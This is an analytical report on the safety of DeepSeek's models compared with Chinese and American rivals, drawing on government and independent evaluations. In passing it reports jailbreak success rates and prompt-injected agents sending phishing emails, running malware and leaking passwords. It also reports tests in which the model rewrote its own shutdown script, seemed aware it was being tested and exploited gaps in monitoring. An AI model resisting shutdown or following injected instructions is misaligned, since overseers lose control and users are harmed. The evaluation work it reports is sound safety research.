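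Zhipu and Moonshot are the investor-funded labs most comparable to DeepSeek. Alibaba funds its AI research from another business, much as High-Flyer did, but it has public shareholders. Evidence on MiniMax is limited because the main American evaluations and ratings leave it out. They also leave out IQuestLab, the other well-known general-purpose lab with a trading parent, so DeepSeek alone has to represent self-funded labs.

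### American tests of DeepSeek's models

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One test measured how often the models complied with openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

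CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks for a user. The testers planted malicious instructions to see whether the agents would follow them instead of doing the user's task. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American models. In a simulated environment, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's passwords.

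Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance, but the conditions favoured the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the models had none of the filters that DeepSeek can apply on its own servers. This is the right way to test what a criminal could do with a download, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully DeepSeek runs its own service. CAISI also had a political assignment. It evaluated Chinese models because a White House plan required it to, and the commerce secretary announced the results as evidence that "American AI dominates".

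Publishing weights probably doesn't explain the whole gap. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights, and TechRepublic puts the American models' compliance at only 5% to 12%. But the test included no models from other Chinese labs, so DeepSeek's poor result could reflect its funding or how Chinese labs worked at the time. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it measured the model's abilities and censorship but not its safeguards.

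DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, shortly before the funding round. CAISI (2026) tested only the model's abilities and cost, and found it about eight months behind the best American models. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety organisation, tested its resistance to misuse. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. DeepSeek was therefore still releasing models with very weak protection against deliberate misuse at the end of its self-funded period.

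### Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek in the same tests

The most useful comparison comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 alongside DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, all without extra filters, as they would run on a user's own computers.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did best of the three. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted new ones better than the other open-weight models. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, though much more often than the American ones. But its safeguards had a large gap. It refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

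Zhipu, an investor-funded lab, therefore did better than DeepSeek. Moonshot also has investors, but CAISI groups its model with DeepSeek's, behind Zhipu's, in its written conclusions. Zhipu's shareholders or customers may have made it more careful, but if having investors explained its result, Moonshot should have benefited too.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is a stronger counterexample. British and American government testers examined it in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers also gave it a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in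 one of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders, so K3 would do worse against a well-protected company. Still, a model's danger depends on its abilities as well as its safeguards. Moonshot was about to publish a model that was better at attacking networks than any earlier open model, with safeguards that didn't prevent such attacks. DeepSeek's models have been less capable of these attacks, so DeepSeek may have created less risk than Moonshot even if its safeguards were no better.

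Zhipu took more care with GLM-5.3, which it launched in August. It delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also planned to limit the most sensitive attack features to vetted security partners, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Zhipu did later publish the weights, and vetting can't restrict people who have downloaded them. But the delay gave defenders some time to prepare, and it came almost four months before DeepSeek published a policy under which it might do the same.

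### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The tests above concern models. The widest comparison of the companies' own practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and each company's overall score is the average, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

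The first two rows of the table compare this index with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The other rows show results from public safety benchmarks that were available to the experts. In these rows, DeepSeek's results are for V4 Pro.

| Measure | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, December 2025 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 2.31 | 2.67 |
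| Overall score, July 2026 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 2.28 | 2.66 |
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| CAIS safety average (lower is better) | 60.2 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 42.3 | 34.8 |

DeepSeek scored 0.47, an F and the lowest of the three Chinese companies in the index, which doesn't include Moonshot or MiniMax. With only three companies, DeepSeek would come last one time in three even if the order were random, and in the previous edition it scored slightly higher than Alibaba. Its score has halved since then, but a change in funding can't explain the drop, because DeepSeek was still self-funded when the institute finished gathering evidence for the newer edition on 3 June 2026.

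Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The institute added two headings, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The experts also decide how much weight to give each heading. But Zhipu and Alibaba were graded under the same changes and fell much less, so DeepSeek probably did fall behind them in what it could show the panel.

DeepSeek also came last of the three on all four benchmarks. All four test the same model, so they are not independent evidence, and on two of them DeepSeek trails Zhipu by only 0.01. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break common laws and company policies, across 5,694 tests. V4 Pro refused 78%, slightly more than Google's and xAI's models did. But its safeguards failed almost every time FAR.AI's researchers attacked them. V4 Pro will often refuse a plainly worded harmful request, but that offers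 little protection against someone trying to get around the refusal.

Having investors doesn't guarantee a good grade. Mistral, an investor-funded French lab, came last in the index with 0.33, and xAI also got an F. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral, both investor-funded, is more than five times the gap between Zhipu and DeepSeek, so the difference between good and bad labs in this index is mostly due to something other than having investors.

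The three leading American labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, score far higher overall than every Chinese company. Much of their lead comes from publishing more. They have written safety frameworks, described their tests in detail and answered the institute's questionnaire. Zhipu also answered it, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. A company may still break a framework it has published. The experts criticised all three American leaders, and Meta, for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

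### What DeepSeek has written about safety

The institute acknowledges that, because it relies mainly on public information, it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. This matters for DeepSeek because, according to Digitimes, the South China Morning Post reported from unnamed sources that the lab had quietly finished evaluating its models for the most serious risks. DeepSeek did not publish the results or say what the evaluation covered. If the report is right, DeepSeek's F for risk assessment reflects its lack of disclosure as well as its safety practices.

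Digitimes also links this silence to funding. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. A lab that isn't raising money has less reason to publish them. On this view, self-funding would lower a lab's grade even if the lab tested its models just as carefully. But the same article gives a second reason that applies to Chinese companies regardless of how they are funded. The authorities are wary of AI risks, and companies fear that publicity about those risks would damage confidence in their products.

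While it was self-funded, DeepSeek gave its fullest account of safety in the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The journal's reviewers got DeepSeek to add this material. DeepSeek reported results from public and in-house safety tests, including tests in many languages and attempts to get past the safeguards. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the filters on its own service raised this considerably. It also warned that R1's better reasoning could make dangerous instructions more practical to follow, and that anyone with the weights could train the protections away.

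This frank assessment doesn't necessarily conflict with what CAISI found the same month, because a model can be about as safe as GPT-4o in ordinary use and still be vulnerable to attacks. CAISI also compared it with newer American models. But DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model, released later in 2025, contained no safety testing, according to the commentary *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*. The *Nature* reviewers seem to have got DeepSeek to disclose its safety results once, without changing what it reports when reviewers don't ask.

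DeepSeek's descriptions of its models' abilities also need checking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rates V4 as comparable to GPT-5.4 in programming contests. V4 was about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance. Under DeepSeek's new risk policy, overestimating a model would lead to stricter checks before release, but a lab that judges its own models could also underestimate them when a release is at stake.

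DeepSeek signed industry commitments in December 2024, but these don't distinguish it from its rivals. The signatories promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about risks. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba a little credit for signing commitments of this kind, but one expert dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference". By June 2026, neither DeepSeek, which has no shareholders, nor Zhipu and Alibaba, which do, had published a safety framework of their own.

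### What has changed since June 2026

DeepSeek has disclosed more since the funding round. It hired Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its model, and Concordia published its findings in November. According to the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026), the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not change or block the report. Concordia ran the same tests on the August model, the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the report the best evidence of whether DeepSeek's models have improved.

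Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models, and it could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. With filters switched on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It refused to help manipulate people more often than the April version did, but still clearly less often than the other models.

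The safeguards remained weak under attack. The model's safety scores, measured out of 100, fell by roughly 40 to 65 points when testers adapted their attacks to it. Adding filters restored between 18 and 47 points, depending on the area, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

In the shutdown test, the model rewrote the script meant to turn it off in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and 12% with them. Concordia advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested, and it might behave better or worse when it thinks the situation is real. Fangcun AI, another Chinese safety group, had also reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps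 in independent tests* (2026).

DeepSeek's December risk policy does much of what the Future of Life Institute had recommended in July. According to ChinaTechNews, it also requires the people who evaluate a model's safety to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. The policy draws on red lines from a risk framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because Concordia has both helped to set the standard and been paid to test a model, more tests from groups that DeepSeek isn't paying would be useful. In early December, the list of updates on the website of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, showed no CAISI tests of a DeepSeek model after V4 Pro's April version.

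The new investors, nearly all of whom have no votes, may have had little to do with these changes. A lack of money probably did not delay them, since High-Flyer could easily have paid for an outside assessment in 2025. The planned stock-market listing is a more plausible explanation, because a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to get its risk procedures in order.

European law is at least as likely an explanation. "Systemic risk", which appears in the titles of both the policy and Concordia's report, is a term from the EU's AI Act. The four areas in DeepSeek's policy nearly match the four that developers following the EU's code of practice have to assess. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, the same month DeepSeek released the model that Concordia tested. DeepSeek would have faced the same risk of fines even if High-Flyer had still been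 its only funder.
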